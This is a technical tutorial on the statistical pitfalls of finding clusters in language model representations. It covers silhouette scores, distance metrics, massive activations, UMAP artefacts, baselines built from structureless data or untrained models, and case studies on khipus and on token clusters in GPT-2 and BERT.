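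Splitting the data doesn't solve the problem. A researcher might find clusters in one half of the points, assign the other half to those clusters, and run the test only on the second half. But the researcher still assigns those points by position. Points on the left go to the left cluster and points on the right go to the right one, so the averages differ even if all the points come from a single cloud. Splitting the data also produced far too many false positives in simulations by Gao and colleagues.

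Their solution compares the observed distance between two cluster centres only with distances that would have led the algorithm to find the same two clusters. It works as follows:

1. Move the two clusters towards or away from each other along the line between their centres, leaving all other points in place.
2. Find all the distances at which the algorithm would still return the same two clusters.
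3. Calculate how often chance would produce a distance at least as large as the observed one, counting only the distances from step 2.

In one of their examples, the centres were 4 apart, and the algorithm found the same clusters at any distance of 2.8 or more. Suppose chance alone would produce a distance of at least 4 with probability 0.0003 and a distance of at least 2.8 with probability 0.02. The ordinary p-value would be 0.0003, but the corrected one would be 0.0003/0.02 = 0.015.

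The correction is exact if the random variation is Gaussian, with the same known variance in every coordinate and no correlations. Model representations rarely meet these conditions without further processing. Gao and colleagues also note that, to make the calculation possible, their method holds more features of the data fixed than necessary, which can reduce its power. *Selective inference for k-means clustering* (2022) extends the approach to K-means, and *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (2023) extends it to individual features.

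A significant result still doesn't show that the clusters are separate. In this model, every point has its own true position plus random noise. If the true positions are spread evenly along a line and the noise is small, the two halves have different means, and the test should detect the difference even though there is no gap between them. The corrected test can support the claim that two clusters differ, but showing that they are separate requires the structureless-data baseline.

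### Why stable clusters may not be real

Researchers also check whether clusters reappear when they repeat the analysis with different random starting points or a different sample of the data. *Clustering Stability* (2010) describes the idea that a good clustering is one that the algorithm finds consistently. Researchers usually measure consistency with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 when two clusterings are identical and about 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance.

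Unstable clusters are a warning sign, but an algorithm can also find stable clusters in data that has no separate groups. In the round cloud simulated by Pinto and colleagues, different random starts gave an average index of only 0.34, because there are many equally good ways to cut a round cloud into seven pieces. The stretched cloud gave an index of 1.00 because it has only one best cut, across its long direction, and K-means found it every time. Cutting an even line in half is just as reproducible, and new samples from the line would give almost the same cut.

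A stable clustering can also have the wrong k. Pinto and colleagues simulated measurements of five types of cell, two of which were very similar. The silhouette score was highest for two clusters, and K-means found the same two in every run. According to *Selecting the Number of Clusters K with a Stability Trade-off* (2020), stability alone can't detect that k is too small, so the paper also requires that no cluster have a stable division of its own. This would help with the cell types, but an evenly filled line has a stable cut at every level, so a comparison with structureless data is still needed.

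### Sample size and separation

The power of a test is the probability that it detects groups that exist. Dalmaijer and colleagues ran simulations in which a silhouette score of 0.5 counted as a detection. Power depended far more on the distance between groups than on the number of points, unlike in most statistical tests, where more data means more power. They recommend 20 to 30 points per expected group and advise against cluster analysis unless the groups are likely to be far apart, which for K-means and HDBSCAN means centres about 4 standard deviations apart.

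More points didn't help much because the silhouette score settles at a value that depends on the shape of the data. If that value is below the 0.5 cut-off, adding data only makes the score more certain to fall below it.

Small groups are harder to detect. With 160 points and centres 4 standard deviations apart, K-means passed the cut-off in all runs when the two groups were equal in size, but in only 59% when one group contained 10% of the points. With 40 points split 90/10, HDBSCAN passed in at most 25% of runs, even with centres 10 standard deviations apart, probably because the small group had only about four points.

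Unlike a fixed cut-off, a comparison with structureless data can detect smaller differences as the number of points grows, because the artificial scores vary less. These differences may come from something other than groups. With tens of thousands of token vectors, for example, slight skew may be enough to reject a matched Gaussian. Researchers with large samples should therefore report how far the real score is from the average artificial score, and check whether the result holds for more than one kind of artificial data.

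A researcher can estimate the test's power before collecting data by simulating groups of the expected size and separation, running the full test on each simulated dataset, and counting how often it detects the groups. If it rarely detects them, a non-significant result on the real data will be only weak evidence that such groups are absent.

### A full example: knotted-cord records

*Structural Pattern Mining in Inka Khipus* (Contreras, 2026) applied the full procedure to khipus, the knotted cords that the Inka Empire used to keep records. The analysis uses the same methods as many studies of model representations, although the data doesn't come from a neural network. It summarises each of the 619 khipus in a public database with 27 numbers, which describe features such as the number and length of its cords, its knot types, its colours, and the direction in which the cords are twisted. UMAP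 reduced these numbers to two dimensions, and HDBSCAN found three clusters, with 17, 159 and 443 khipus.

The clusters had a silhouette score of 0.82 in the two-dimensional UMAP picture but only 0.062 in the original 27 dimensions. UMAP inflates the first score, so Contreras relied on the second. The audit compared the second score with those from 1,000 datasets with independently permuted columns and 1,000 matched Gaussian datasets, rerunning UMAP and HDBSCAN on each. It then repeated the comparison after removing incomplete or questionable records.

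| Records included | Khipus | Clusters | Score | p, permuted columns | p, matched Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 619 | 3 | 0.062 | 0.949 | 0.036 |
| Without empty records | 612 | 3 | 0.068 | 0.823 | 0.021 |
| Also without khipus missing the twist of 20% or more of their cords | 467 | 2 | 0.192 | 0.009 | 0.002 |
| Also without records from one contributor's account | 430 | 3 | 0.107 | 0.926 | 0.043 |

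For the full collection, the clusters are significant at the 5% level when compared with the matched Gaussian, but not when compared with the permuted columns. Many of the 27 columns contain many zeros and a few very high values. Permuting the columns keeps this pattern, while a Gaussian replaces it with smooth bell curves. Points with the same zeros lie close together, which can look like clustering even if the columns are unrelated. Contreras therefore attributes the Gaussian result to how values are distributed within the columns, not to groups of khipus.

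The permuted datasets had an average silhouette score of 0.259, far above the real score of 0.062. HDBSCAN found the clusters in the UMAP picture, so they need not be compact in the original 27 dimensions. Differences in how spread out the clusters are probably lowered the real score further. At least 14 of the 17 khipus in the smallest cluster have no recorded knots or colours, so they share many zeros and are likely to lie close together. The largest cluster contains fully described khipus that vary widely in size and design, so some of them probably have negative silhouette values. In the real data, a khipu with many cords also tends to have many knots, so differences in size can account for much of the distance between khipus within a cluster.

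The clusters came mainly from missing records. Cords can be twisted in two directions, called S and Z, and the analysis entered a zero wherever the database had no value. In the smallest cluster, no cord had a recorded direction. In the middle one, 68% of cords were marked as unspecified, and most of the rest were Z. In the largest, 90% were S. A simple decision tree that used only the amounts of missing information predicted a khipu's cluster with 91% accuracy, compared with 72% for always guessing the largest cluster. Among the 430 khipus left after the exclusions, the tree did no better than guessing.

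The result for 467 khipus is the one exception. Its p-value of 0.009 for permuted columns is still significant after a Bonferroni correction for four tests, which lowers the threshold to 0.0125. The signal disappeared when Contreras removed 37 records uploaded from one contributor's account. At two sites, the twist directions in these records differed from those in the other records. The cause is unknown and the records may be correct, but a pattern that depends on 37 records from one source is weak evidence about khipus in general.

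The first version of the paper, from July 2026, interpreted the clusters as types of khipu. It reported that 85.3% of the cords in one cluster had an S twist, but that figure was the share with no recorded twist. The revised version, from November 2026, withdrew the interpretation.

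## How distance, dimension and averaging change the score

In Contreras's test, the same khipu clusters scored 0.82 in a UMAP drawing but 0.06 in the original 27 dimensions. The distance formula, the scaling of the coordinates and the method of averaging can also change the score for the same data. A baseline is therefore valid only if it uses the same settings as the score.

### Euclidean, squared and cosine distance

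In the earlier example of two classes whose centres are 6 apart in 768 dimensions, the silhouette score is 0.01. Squaring the distances raises it to (1,572 − 1,536)/1,572, or about 0.02. When distances vary little, squaring them turns a positive score s into about 2s − s². Small scores nearly double, and 0.5 becomes 0.75, which moves it from "weak" to "strong structure" under the usual cut-offs.

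Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It equals half the squared Euclidean distance between them after each is scaled to length 1. This squaring alone tends to make silhouette scores higher with cosine distance than with Euclidean distance.

The vectors in a language model often share a large offset, meaning they all lie far from the origin in roughly the same direction. An offset doesn't affect Euclidean distances, but it changes the angles between vectors. The table shows how two offsets and one very large coordinate would change the score for the two classes, assuming very large samples.

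| Change to the data | Euclidean | Squared Euclidean | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the classes lie on opposite sides of the origin) | 0.011 | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| Offset of 100 at right angles to the class difference | 0.011 | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| Offset of 100 along the class difference | 0.011 | 0.023 | 0.002 |
| One extra coordinate, unrelated to class, with a standard deviation of 100 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.005 |

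An offset at right angles to the class difference shrinks the average cosine distance from about 1 to 0.07, but the score doesn't change because all the distances shrink by about the same factor. If the offset lies along the class difference, both classes point in almost the same direction from the origin, so cosine distance barely separates them.

Offsets in real models can be very large. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) reports an average cosine of 0.996 between two random sentences in GPT-2. Subtracting the average vector from every point before calculating cosine distances removes the offset.

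### Very large coordinates

A few coordinates of a language model's activations can be far larger than the rest. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) counts an activation as "massive" if its size is above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median. Some of these values appear only for particular tokens. In the last layer of many models, *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) found other coordinates that are extreme for most inputs.

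A large coordinate that is the same for every input only adds to the offset. According to *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026), the average vector is concentrated on the massive coordinates in models where those coordinates are strong. A large coordinate that varies between inputs affects every distance formula, as the last row of the table shows.

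A single large coordinate can also produce a very high score. Suppose one coordinate is 1,000 for some tokens and 0 for the others, and the remaining coordinates are noise, as in the example. Labeling tokens only by whether they have the high value would give a Euclidean silhouette score of 0.96.

In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found that one to five coordinates accounted for most of the variation in similarity between tokens in the models they studied. These coordinates had little influence on the models' behaviour, but in many cases removing just one of them completely changed which tokens were similar.

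Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) give a newer example in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*. For each of four languages, they averaged the difference between a model's vectors for negated sentences and for the same sentences without the negation. In Gemma 3 4B, the resulting directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 across languages. Setting one coordinate to zero lowered this to 0.64. In the smaller Gemma 3 1B, the same step raised it from 0.54 to 0.64. They also used the directions to add or remove negation in the models' translations. Although zeroing the coordinate strongly affected similarity, it changed the success rate of these edits by less than one percentage point on average.

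Other distance formulas are less sensitive to such coordinates. Parupudi tested 19 similarity measures on 19 models, using sentence pairs with known labels, such as similarity ratings. In the nine models where a single coordinate held more than 1% of the variance, a measure based on the rank order of the coordinates beat cosine by 0.053 in rank correlation with the labels. Manhattan distance, which adds absolute differences without squaring them, beat cosine by 0.028 in the same models. In the other ten, the best alternative gained only 0.001 over cosine. These results concern sentence pairs rather than clusters, but a silhouette score depends on the same distances.

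Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardising, which means subtracting each coordinate's average and dividing by its standard deviation. This removes the effect of the extra coordinate in the table, but it can also shrink a real class difference. If the two classes in the example differ in only one coordinate, that coordinate has a standard deviation of 3.2 over all the points, while the others have 1. Standardising reduces the distance between the centres from 6 to 1.9, and the Euclidean score falls from 0.011 to 0.001. Researchers should therefore report scores with and without standardising.

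### Dimension and projection

The table shows the Euclidean score for the same two classes when the researcher keeps the direction that separates them and discards some or all of the directions that contain only noise.

| Dimensions kept | Silhouette score |
|---|---|
| 768 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.40 |
| 1 (the line joining the centres) | 0.80 |

A linear boundary separates the classes equally well in every row. The score changes because each noise dimension adds about the same amount to distances within and between classes. *Deep Clustering Evaluation* (Wang and Ye, 2024) shows that the score approaches 0 for any partition if the number of points stays fixed and all distances become nearly equal as dimensions are added.

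The score of 0.80 is legitimate if the researcher knows the direction in advance. A direction found from the labels will partly fit chance differences between the groups. For example, if 200 points in 768 dimensions are randomly split into two groups of 100, the group averages will be about √(2 × 768/100) = 3.9 apart. Projected onto the line joining these averages, the same points score about 0.68, although new points would score about 0. The researcher should therefore find the direction using one part of the data and calculate the score on another. If each prompt contributes several tokens, they should all go in the same part.

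Principal component analysis (PCA) reduces dimensions without using labels. It finds the direction in which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on, and the researcher keeps the first few. In the example, the line joining the centres has a variance of 10 and every other direction has a variance of 1, so with enough points PCA would find that line and the score along it would be close to 0.80. If the data also had the extra coordinate with a standard deviation of 100, the first component would be that coordinate, and keeping only that component would give a score of about 0.

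Researchers often keep enough principal components to cover a fixed share of the variance, but the number needed can differ greatly between models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that one or two components cover 50% to 90% of the variance in layers with massive activations, while models without them need hundreds. Silhouette scores calculated after this reduction are not comparable between the two kinds of model.

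### Scores measured in a drawing

A silhouette score calculated from the positions of points in a UMAP or t-SNE plot measures separation in the plot, which can differ from separation in the original data. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves that a t-SNE plot of two groups of equal size can have a perfect score of 1 even when the original data's score is positive but arbitrarily close to 0.

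t-SNE uses only the relative closeness of points. For each point, it gives every other point a weight that shrinks exponentially with squared distance, then divides each weight by their sum. Adding the same amount to all squared distances multiplies every weight by the same factor, which the division cancels. The t-SNE plot therefore stays the same, while the silhouette score in the original space moves towards 0. UMAP doesn't have exactly this property, but it behaved similarly in experiments by Bergam and colleagues.

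In the example with 768 dimensions, the noise adds roughly 1,500 to every squared distance, so a method that ignores this amount could reveal two real classes that barely show in the Euclidean score. Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) make a similar argument about cell data in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*. Known cell types had much higher silhouette scores in t-SNE and UMAP drawings than in the original space, and more than 90% of cells could be classified correctly from their neighbours in the drawing. They suggest that the original distances may be at fault.

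Lause and colleagues were responding to Chari and Pachter's *The specious art of single-cell genomics* (2023), which found that neighbours predict a cell's label less well in two dimensions than in higher-dimensional representations. However, Lause and colleagues also advise against using two-dimensional plots for quantitative analysis.

The same property can exaggerate tiny differences. Bergam and colleagues started with 200 points, all the same distance apart, so no partition had any support in the data. Changing the squared distances by at most 1% produced very different drawings, some with clear clusters. Contreras also got a materially different UMAP drawing, with 12 clusters and a silhouette score of 0.527, when he ran the same code on the same khipu data in a second software environment.

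*Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) points out that the score of a drawing can't show whether the separation is an artefact. Developers also use such scores to compare drawing methods, as in *Dimension Reduction with Locally Adjusted Graphs* (2024). This comparison favours methods that draw clusters far apart. A drawing can suggest that a model's representations contain groups, but the evidence for them should come from the original vectors or from a projection with its own baseline.

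### Averaging by point or by group

In the earlier example of unequal spread, averaging over all points gives a silhouette score of -0.09. Averaging within each class first gives -0.21 for the diffuse class and almost 1 for the tight one, so the average over the two classes is about 0.40. Shuffled labels average about 0 with both methods, so the original labels score far below chance with the first method and far above it with the second.

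*Revisiting Silhouette Aggregation* (Pavlopoulos, Vardakas and Likas, 2024) describes a simulation of four groups of 100 points, which scored 0.62 whether the silhouette was averaged over points or over groups. Adding 5,000 points to one distant group raised the average over points by 41%, although two of the other groups still overlapped. The average over groups barely changed. In a real dataset of forest types with very unequal clusters, K-means clusters scored 0.08 when averaged over points and 0.25 when averaged over groups.

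Scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, averages over points, while the R package clusterCrit averages over groups. Researchers who average over groups should draw any subsample separately from each group. Pavlopoulos and colleagues found that randomly subsampling from all the points made the average over groups unstable when the groups were very unequal in size.

Semoglou, Likas and Pavlopoulos (2026) note in *Composite Silhouette* that averaging over groups can give too much weight to noise in small groups, while averaging over points can hide those groups. Averaging over groups suits the claim that each topic forms a cluster, because a rare topic is as relevant to that claim as a common one. Averaging over points suits the claim that most inputs lie in clear clusters. If the two averages differ, each group's score will show why.

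### Choosing the number of groups or the layer

Pavlopoulos and colleagues used the highest silhouette score to choose k, the number of K-means clusters, in eight real datasets with known classes. The chosen k matched the number of classes in one dataset when they averaged the score over points and in two when they averaged it over groups. These results give little reason to treat the highest-scoring k as the number of categories in a model, although the known classes may not be the best clusters in every dataset.

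Picking the best layer has a similar effect. If a model has 40 layers and the labels are unrelated to its representations, the highest score will be about 2.2 standard deviations above the average shuffled score, assuming the layers are independent. At least one layer would then pass an uncorrected 5% test 87% of the time. Layers are usually similar to their neighbours, so the real figures are lower, but the bias remains. The researcher can correct for it by repeating the choice of layer in every shuffle, or by choosing the layer using half of the prompts and reporting its score on the other half.

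Splitting the prompts gives a fair score for the chosen layer, but it doesn't show that this layer represents the categories best. A layer may score highest because it lacks a coordinate with very large values that dominates the distances in other layers. Plotting the score and its baseline for every layer, with and without standardising the coordinates, makes this easier to spot.

### Comparing layers and models

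Wang and Ye prove that comparing silhouette scores can fail to identify the better partition when each partition has its own space, as when several neural networks each produce vectors and clusters. Their proof holds even if the score ranks partitions perfectly within each space. For example, a network that pushes its clusters far apart but misplaces some points can score higher than one with closer clusters and no misplaced points.

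One solution is to score every partition in the same space, or in several spaces that rank the partitions similarly. This works for comparing clusters, but not for comparing how well two models separate the same topic labels, because that comparison is between the spaces themselves.

Subtracting the average shuffled score only partly corrects for differences between spaces. For the two classes in the example, shuffled labels score about 0 both in 768 dimensions and on the line joining the centres, but the real labels score 0.01 in 768 dimensions and 0.80 on the line. A measure with the same meaning in every space, such as a classifier's accuracy on new inputs, is better for comparing models, although it measures something different.

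### Evenly spread vectors

Representations are isotropic if they vary equally in every direction. Some researchers recommend adjusting representations to make them more isotropic, partly because cosine similarity then works better. Mickus and Attieh argue that this goal is incompatible with a high silhouette score:

1. A high score requires large distances between points in different groups and small distances between points in the same group. They simplify this to a sum of squared distances over all pairs, with a plus sign for pairs from different groups and a minus sign for pairs from the same group.
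2. The variance of a coordinate is proportional to the sum of its squared differences over all pairs of points.
3. They measure isotropy by how close these variances are to being equal, and simplify this to the sum of all squared distances, with a plus sign for every pair.
4. Distances within a group therefore have to be small for a high silhouette score but large for isotropy. Both sums can be as large as possible only if no two points share a label.

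In one experiment on four classification tasks, isotropy fell as silhouette scores rose, with correlations between -0.81 and -0.98. Results were similar on eight more language tasks with three models.

The argument does not hold in general. Mickus and Attieh acknowledge that step 3 leaves out a term that makes isotropy independent of overall scale. Without that term, doubling every coordinate would appear to make the vectors more isotropic. Three groups of equal size, each collapsed to one corner of an equilateral triangle, are also a counterexample, because they have a silhouette score of 1 and equal variance in both dimensions of the plane.

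Tightly collapsed groups can be isotropic, with equal variance in every direction, only if there are at least d + 1 groups in d dimensions. Six such topics vary in at most five directions, so they can't be isotropic in 768 dimensions. Isotropy and tight clustering therefore conflict when there are few classes and many dimensions, as is usual in studies of language models. Any processing step that equalises the variance across directions will probably lower silhouette scores. But uneven variance doesn't imply clusters, since one massive coordinate can make the variance very uneven without producing any groups.

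### Evidence from cell biology

Biologists have used silhouette scores on a large scale to compare representations of individual cells based on their gene activity. Samples from different laboratories or donors also have technical differences, known as batch effects. Integration methods try to remove these effects from the vectors that represent the cells while keeping cell types apart.

Researchers use silhouette scores to judge single-cell data integration in two ways. They look for a high score when cells are grouped by type and a score near 0 when cells are grouped by batch, because the batches should overlap. Rautenstrauch and Ohler (2025), in *Shortcomings of silhouette in single-cell integration benchmarking*, found 66 publications in Nature Portfolio journals that used the score to judge the removal of batch effects. They argue that neither use is reliable.

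For batch labels, the main fault is the "nearest-cluster issue". Suppose batches 1 and 2 are completely mixed, as are batches 3 and 4, but the two pairs are 100 apart. Every cell is as close to the other batch in its pair as to its own, so its silhouette value, s, is about 0. The usual batch measure, 1 − |s|, is then close to its best value of 1, even though a large batch effect remains.

Rautenstrauch and Ohler tested both uses on versions of real datasets that ranged from unintegrated to well integrated:

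| Dataset | Score for batch labels | Score for cell types |
|---|---|---|
| Bone marrow, 69,249 cells | Favoured worse versions with stronger batch effects | Almost the same for unintegrated and poorly integrated versions |
| Human Lung Cell Atlas, 584,944 cells | Correct order, but small differences | Similar for poorly and well integrated versions |
| Human Breast Cell Atlas, 51,367 cells | Reversed the order and favoured the worst version | Correct order |

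In the bone marrow data, differences between laboratories were larger than differences between donors at the same laboratory, the pattern that causes the nearest-cluster issue. The failure in the breast data shows that the problem can also occur in experiments with other designs.

Their modified score, BRAS, defines b as the average distance to cells in all other batches rather than in the nearest one, and uses cosine distance by default. As before, the researcher calculates 1 − |s| separately for each cell type and averages the results. In the example with four batches, if distances within a pair average 1, b becomes (1 + 100 + 100)/3 = 67. The silhouette value is then 0.99 and the batch measure falls to 0.01. BRAS ranked all the real datasets and the simulated gene data correctly. To judge how well cell types are preserved, they recommend clustering the cells and comparing the clusters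 with the known types, using a measure such as the adjusted Rand index.

The nearest-cluster issue follows from the formula, so it also applies to language models. *LASA*, for example, used a fall in the silhouette score for language labels as a sign that languages come together in the middle layers. But the score could also fall if languages merged only in pairs, such as Spanish with Portuguese, while the pairs stayed far apart. Calculating b from all other languages, instead of only the nearest one, would distinguish the two cases.

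Studies of language models also use external labels instead of found clusters and compare scores across different spaces, two practices that Rautenstrauch and Ohler criticise. Their tests don't show how often this leads to a wrong ranking of layers or models, because the variation between groups may be very different in language models. Biologists also usually know that batch effects are unwanted, whereas a difference between languages in a model may be unwanted for one purpose and useful for another.

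### Other cluster-quality indices

Switching to another index solves only some of these problems. The Calinski-Harabasz index divides the spread of the group centres by the spread within groups, and higher values are better. For the two example classes with 300 points each, the index is about 8 in 768 dimensions and about 5,400 on the line joining the centres. It also gives large groups more weight, but it avoids the nearest-cluster issue because it compares each group with the centre of all the data.

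For each pair of groups, the Davies-Bouldin index divides their combined spread by the distance between their centres, so lower values are better. It then averages the worst value for each group. Every group counts equally, but the index has the nearest-cluster issue because each group's value depends on one neighbour. Both indices also fail on the three rings described earlier, because the rings share a centre.

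Density-based indices compare the density of points within groups with the density between them. They can score rings and crescents as valid clusters, but they estimate density from distances, so massive coordinates, noise dimensions and UMAP still affect them. Scores from any of these indices still need to be compared with a baseline.

### Settings to report

Readers can interpret or reproduce a silhouette score only if the paper states:

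- the model, layer and token position, and the number of points and prompts
- any centring, standardising, removal of coordinates or projection, with the number of dimensions kept and whether the step used the labels
- the distance formula
- whether the groups are external labels or found clusters, with the size of each group
- whether the average is over points or groups, with the score for each group
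- the size of any subsample and how the researchers drew it
- every value of k, layer and other setting that they tried, and how they chose among them
- the average and spread of the baseline scores, calculated with the same settings

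## How to tell whether training produced the clusters

Even in a model with random weights, external labels can score higher than shuffled labels, and the clusters found can score higher than those found in structureless data. Both tests depend only on where the points lie, so they can't show whether training put them there. To show that training produced the clusters, a researcher has to repeat the analysis on a comparable untrained model.

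### Groups that need no learning

Prompts can form clusters because of the tokens they share, even in an untrained network. Suppose a network gives each distinct token a random vector of length 1 and represents a 20-token prompt by the average of its token vectors. In many dimensions, random vectors are almost at right angles, so the similarity between two prompts comes mostly from the tokens they share. If two prompts on the same topic share 6 tokens and two prompts on different topics share 2, the same-topic prompts will usually have more similar representations.

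1. For two prompts on the same topic, subtracting one average from the other cancels the shared tokens and leaves 14 from each prompt. The squared distance is (14 + 14)/20² = 0.07, so a is 0.265.
2. For two prompts on different topics, 18 tokens remain from each. The squared distance is (18 + 18)/20² = 0.09, so b is 0.300.
3. The silhouette score for the topic labels is (0.300 − 0.265)/0.300, or about 0.12.

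Shuffled labels would give a silhouette score just below 0, so the topics would easily pass a permutation test even though the network has learned nothing about cooking or law.

The architecture can also pull points together, because attention mixes information between tokens. Suppose a prompt has 500 tokens whose vectors start at right angles, and each layer adds the average of all the vectors to each one. After L layers, the cosine similarity between any two tokens is (4^L − 1)/(4^L − 1 + 500), which is 0.11 after three layers and 0.97 after seven. If several such prompts have no tokens in common, each prompt's tokens gather around a different average. With the prompts as labels, the Euclidean silhouette score rises from 0 to 0.83 in seven layers without any training.

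High-dimensional geometry tends to produce regular shapes rather than clusters. The cosine between two random directions in 2,048 dimensions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√2048 ≈ 0.02. Almost every pair is close to a right angle, so finding two concepts at right angles is weak evidence that a model has learned anything about them.

### The untrained-model baseline

The procedure resembles the structureless-data baseline, but it replaces the weights instead of the points:

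1. Run the full analysis on the trained model and record the score, along with the average score for shuffled labels.
2. Build a copy with the same architecture and tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), and draw its weights at random.
3. Run the same inputs through the copy and repeat the full analysis, including any choice of layer, projection or number of clusters.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new random weights.
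5. Compare the trained model's score with the spread of the untrained scores.

Each random copy counts as one observation, however many prompts it processes. With 19 copies, the lowest possible p-value is 1/20 = 0.05. The copies need no training, so the only computation required is running the inputs through them.

Researchers use several versions of this baseline, and each keeps different properties of the trained model. In the table, "embeddings" means the vectors a model stores for each token in its vocabulary.

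| Baseline | What it keeps | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | The architecture and the developers' starting values | Everything that training changed, including the size of the weights |
| Matched random weights | The architecture and the overall size (norm) of each weight matrix, or its mean and variance | The learned pattern within each matrix |
| Matched random weights with trained embeddings | The above, plus the learned token vectors | Whatever the layers learned |
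| Shuffled embeddings | The full set of learned token vectors | Which token has which vector |
| Fresh noise for every token | The trained layers | Any consistent link between a token and its vector |
| Random vectors | The number of points and dimensions | Everything else, including the input text |

The size of the weights matters because each layer adds its output to a running total. If the initial weights are small, the layers add little, and the untrained model's vectors stay close to its embeddings. Random weights matched in size to the trained ones add roughly as much as the trained ones do, which usually makes the comparison fairer.

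Comparing two randomized versions of the network can show where the clusters come from. If topics cluster with trained embeddings and random layers, but not when the embeddings are random too, the learned token vectors are enough to produce the clusters. Random vectors are the easiest baseline to beat because they don't depend on the text. In the example of 20-token prompts, an untrained network would score higher than random vectors because of vocabulary alone.

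### Token clusters in GPT-2, ALBERT and BERT

In July 2026, the LessWrong forum post *Do Metastable Token Clusters Exist in Trained Transformers?* used untrained models as a baseline for clusters among the tokens within a prompt. It tested a theory by Geshkovski and colleagues, who proved that tokens form clusters, and eventually merge into a single point, if every weight matrix in attention is the identity (a matrix that leaves vectors unchanged). The experiments used nine texts of up to about 512 tokens, including part of the *Iliad*, some Python code and a string of full stops. The trained models were BERT, four sizes of GPT-2, and two sizes of ALBERT, which applies the same layer repeatedly. The baselines were copies of GPT-2 Large and ALBERT Base with random weights, matched in norm to the trained ones.

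One measure was the share of token pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.9. In trained GPT-2 Large and XL, this share stayed between about 0.01 and 0.16, while in the random copy of GPT-2 Large it levelled off at about 0.75. Trained ALBERT Base had almost no such pairs after its normal 12 layers, but in its random copy every pair was above 0.9 by about layer 3.

The post also reports results from HDBSCAN, run on the cosine distances with a minimum group size of 2. HDBSCAN found groups in every model, trained or random. The trained models typically had about 50 groups, while the random copies had fewer, tighter groups with more tokens in each. In both kinds of model, roughly half of the tokens belonged to a group. The groups in trained models lasted for several layers, whereas the random ALBERT had many short-lived groups that then all merged.

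These results support the view that the architecture is enough to bring tokens together, so token clusters in a trained model are not evidence of learning. In GPT-2 Large and ALBERT Base, training mainly spread the tokens out. This fits the mathematical model by Isobe and colleagues, in which training lets tokens leave their clusters near the final layers. Training may not have this effect in every model. The trained GPT-2 Small reached a share of 0.87 to 0.97, but without a random copy of that model, we can't tell whether training raised or lowered the share.

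The minimum group size of 2 makes the HDBSCAN results much weaker evidence. Among 500 random directions in a high-dimensional space, about half belong to a pair of points that are each other's nearest neighbours, or roughly 125 pairs. HDBSCAN would not report all of them, but with this setting a single pair that stands out slightly can count as a cluster. HDBSCAN will therefore almost certainly find some clusters in every model, and a count of 50 is hard to interpret without the count for random directions. A minimum size of 10, for example, would show whether larger groups remain.

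The post describes most of the stable nearest-neighbour groups in trained models as semantic, but this mainly means that a group contains different tokens rather than repeats of the same one. Those tokens may or may not be related in meaning.

The cosine measure doesn't depend on HDBSCAN, but it is affected by any offset that all the tokens share. In the example of 500 tokens, the growth of the average vector accounts for the entire rise in cosine similarity, and the Euclidean distances between tokens of the same prompt don't change at all. Part of the collapse in the random models could also come from a growing offset. Repeating the measurement after subtracting the average vector would show whether it does.

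### Do categories form simplices?

A simplex generalises the triangle to any number of dimensions. In three dimensions it is a tetrahedron, which has four corners. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) claimed that language models represent simple categories as simplices, with mammal, bird, reptile and fish at the four corners of a tetrahedron. It also claimed that levels of a hierarchy are at right angles, so that the step from "animal" to "mammal", for example, is at right angles to the vector for "animal".

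The points in this study are output vectors, not activations. A model stores one such vector for each token in its vocabulary and multiplies it with the final representation to get that token's score. Park and colleagues whitened these vectors, transforming them so that they vary equally in every direction. They then tested the claims on Google's Gemma model, using 957 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy.

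Golechha and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, argue that these results are "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces". They ran the original code on emotion words and on five invented categories of about 100 unrelated objects each. The plots showed much the same right angles and simplices, which also appeared with random, untrained output vectors.

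The argument is convincing for the simplices. Three points form a triangle unless they lie on one line, and four form a tetrahedron unless they lie in one plane. In 2,048 dimensions, any set of up to 2,049 points forms a simplex unless its arrangement is very unusual. Four category vectors will therefore form a tetrahedron whatever words the categories contain.

The right angles are less simple, because they depend on whether the two concepts share words. Suppose whitening has given every token vector a length of 1 and put them all at right angles, and suppose a concept's vector is the average of its tokens:

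1. If the parent concept has p tokens, the dot product of its vector with itself is 1/p. (The dot product multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results, and is 0 for vectors at right angles.)
2. The child's tokens are all among the parent's tokens, so the dot product of the two concept vectors is also 1/p.
3. The step from parent to child is the child's vector minus the parent's. Its dot product with the parent is 1/p − 1/p = 0.

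The right angle appears for any invented hierarchy in which the parent includes the child's words. Gemma has far more tokens than dimensions, so whitening can't make all its token vectors exactly perpendicular, but invented hierarchies can still produce nearly right angles.

Park, the first author, agreed that the original experiments did not have enough baselines and added several in a new version of the paper. One baseline shuffled the output vectors among the tokens. A child group might then contain "dog", "sandwich" and "running", and its parent group would contain those three words plus "France", "scientist" and "diamond". The right angles remained, as the calculation predicts. Park then split the data used to estimate the vectors, so that parent and child no longer shared words. After that, the right angles disappeared for the shuffled vectors but remained for the real ones.

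The simplified model shows why the split matters. If the parent's vector is the average of 50 tokens and the child's is the average of 10 other tokens, their dot product is 0. The cosine between the parent and the step to the child is then −1/√(1 + 50/10) = −0.41, far from a right angle. High dimension alone therefore can't explain the result for the real words. A plausible explanation is that the output vectors of animal words have something in common, so an average over some of them resembles an average over others.

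Golechha and colleagues also objected that the method made sadness and joy look perpendicular, when they expected the two to point in opposite directions. Park replied that the plot didn't include an estimated vector for joy. With both vectors estimated, sadness had a cosine of 0.22 with joy and 0.68 with the difference between the two. These figures undermine the plot as a counterexample to the hierarchy result, but they also show that the method doesn't make sadness and joy point in opposite directions.

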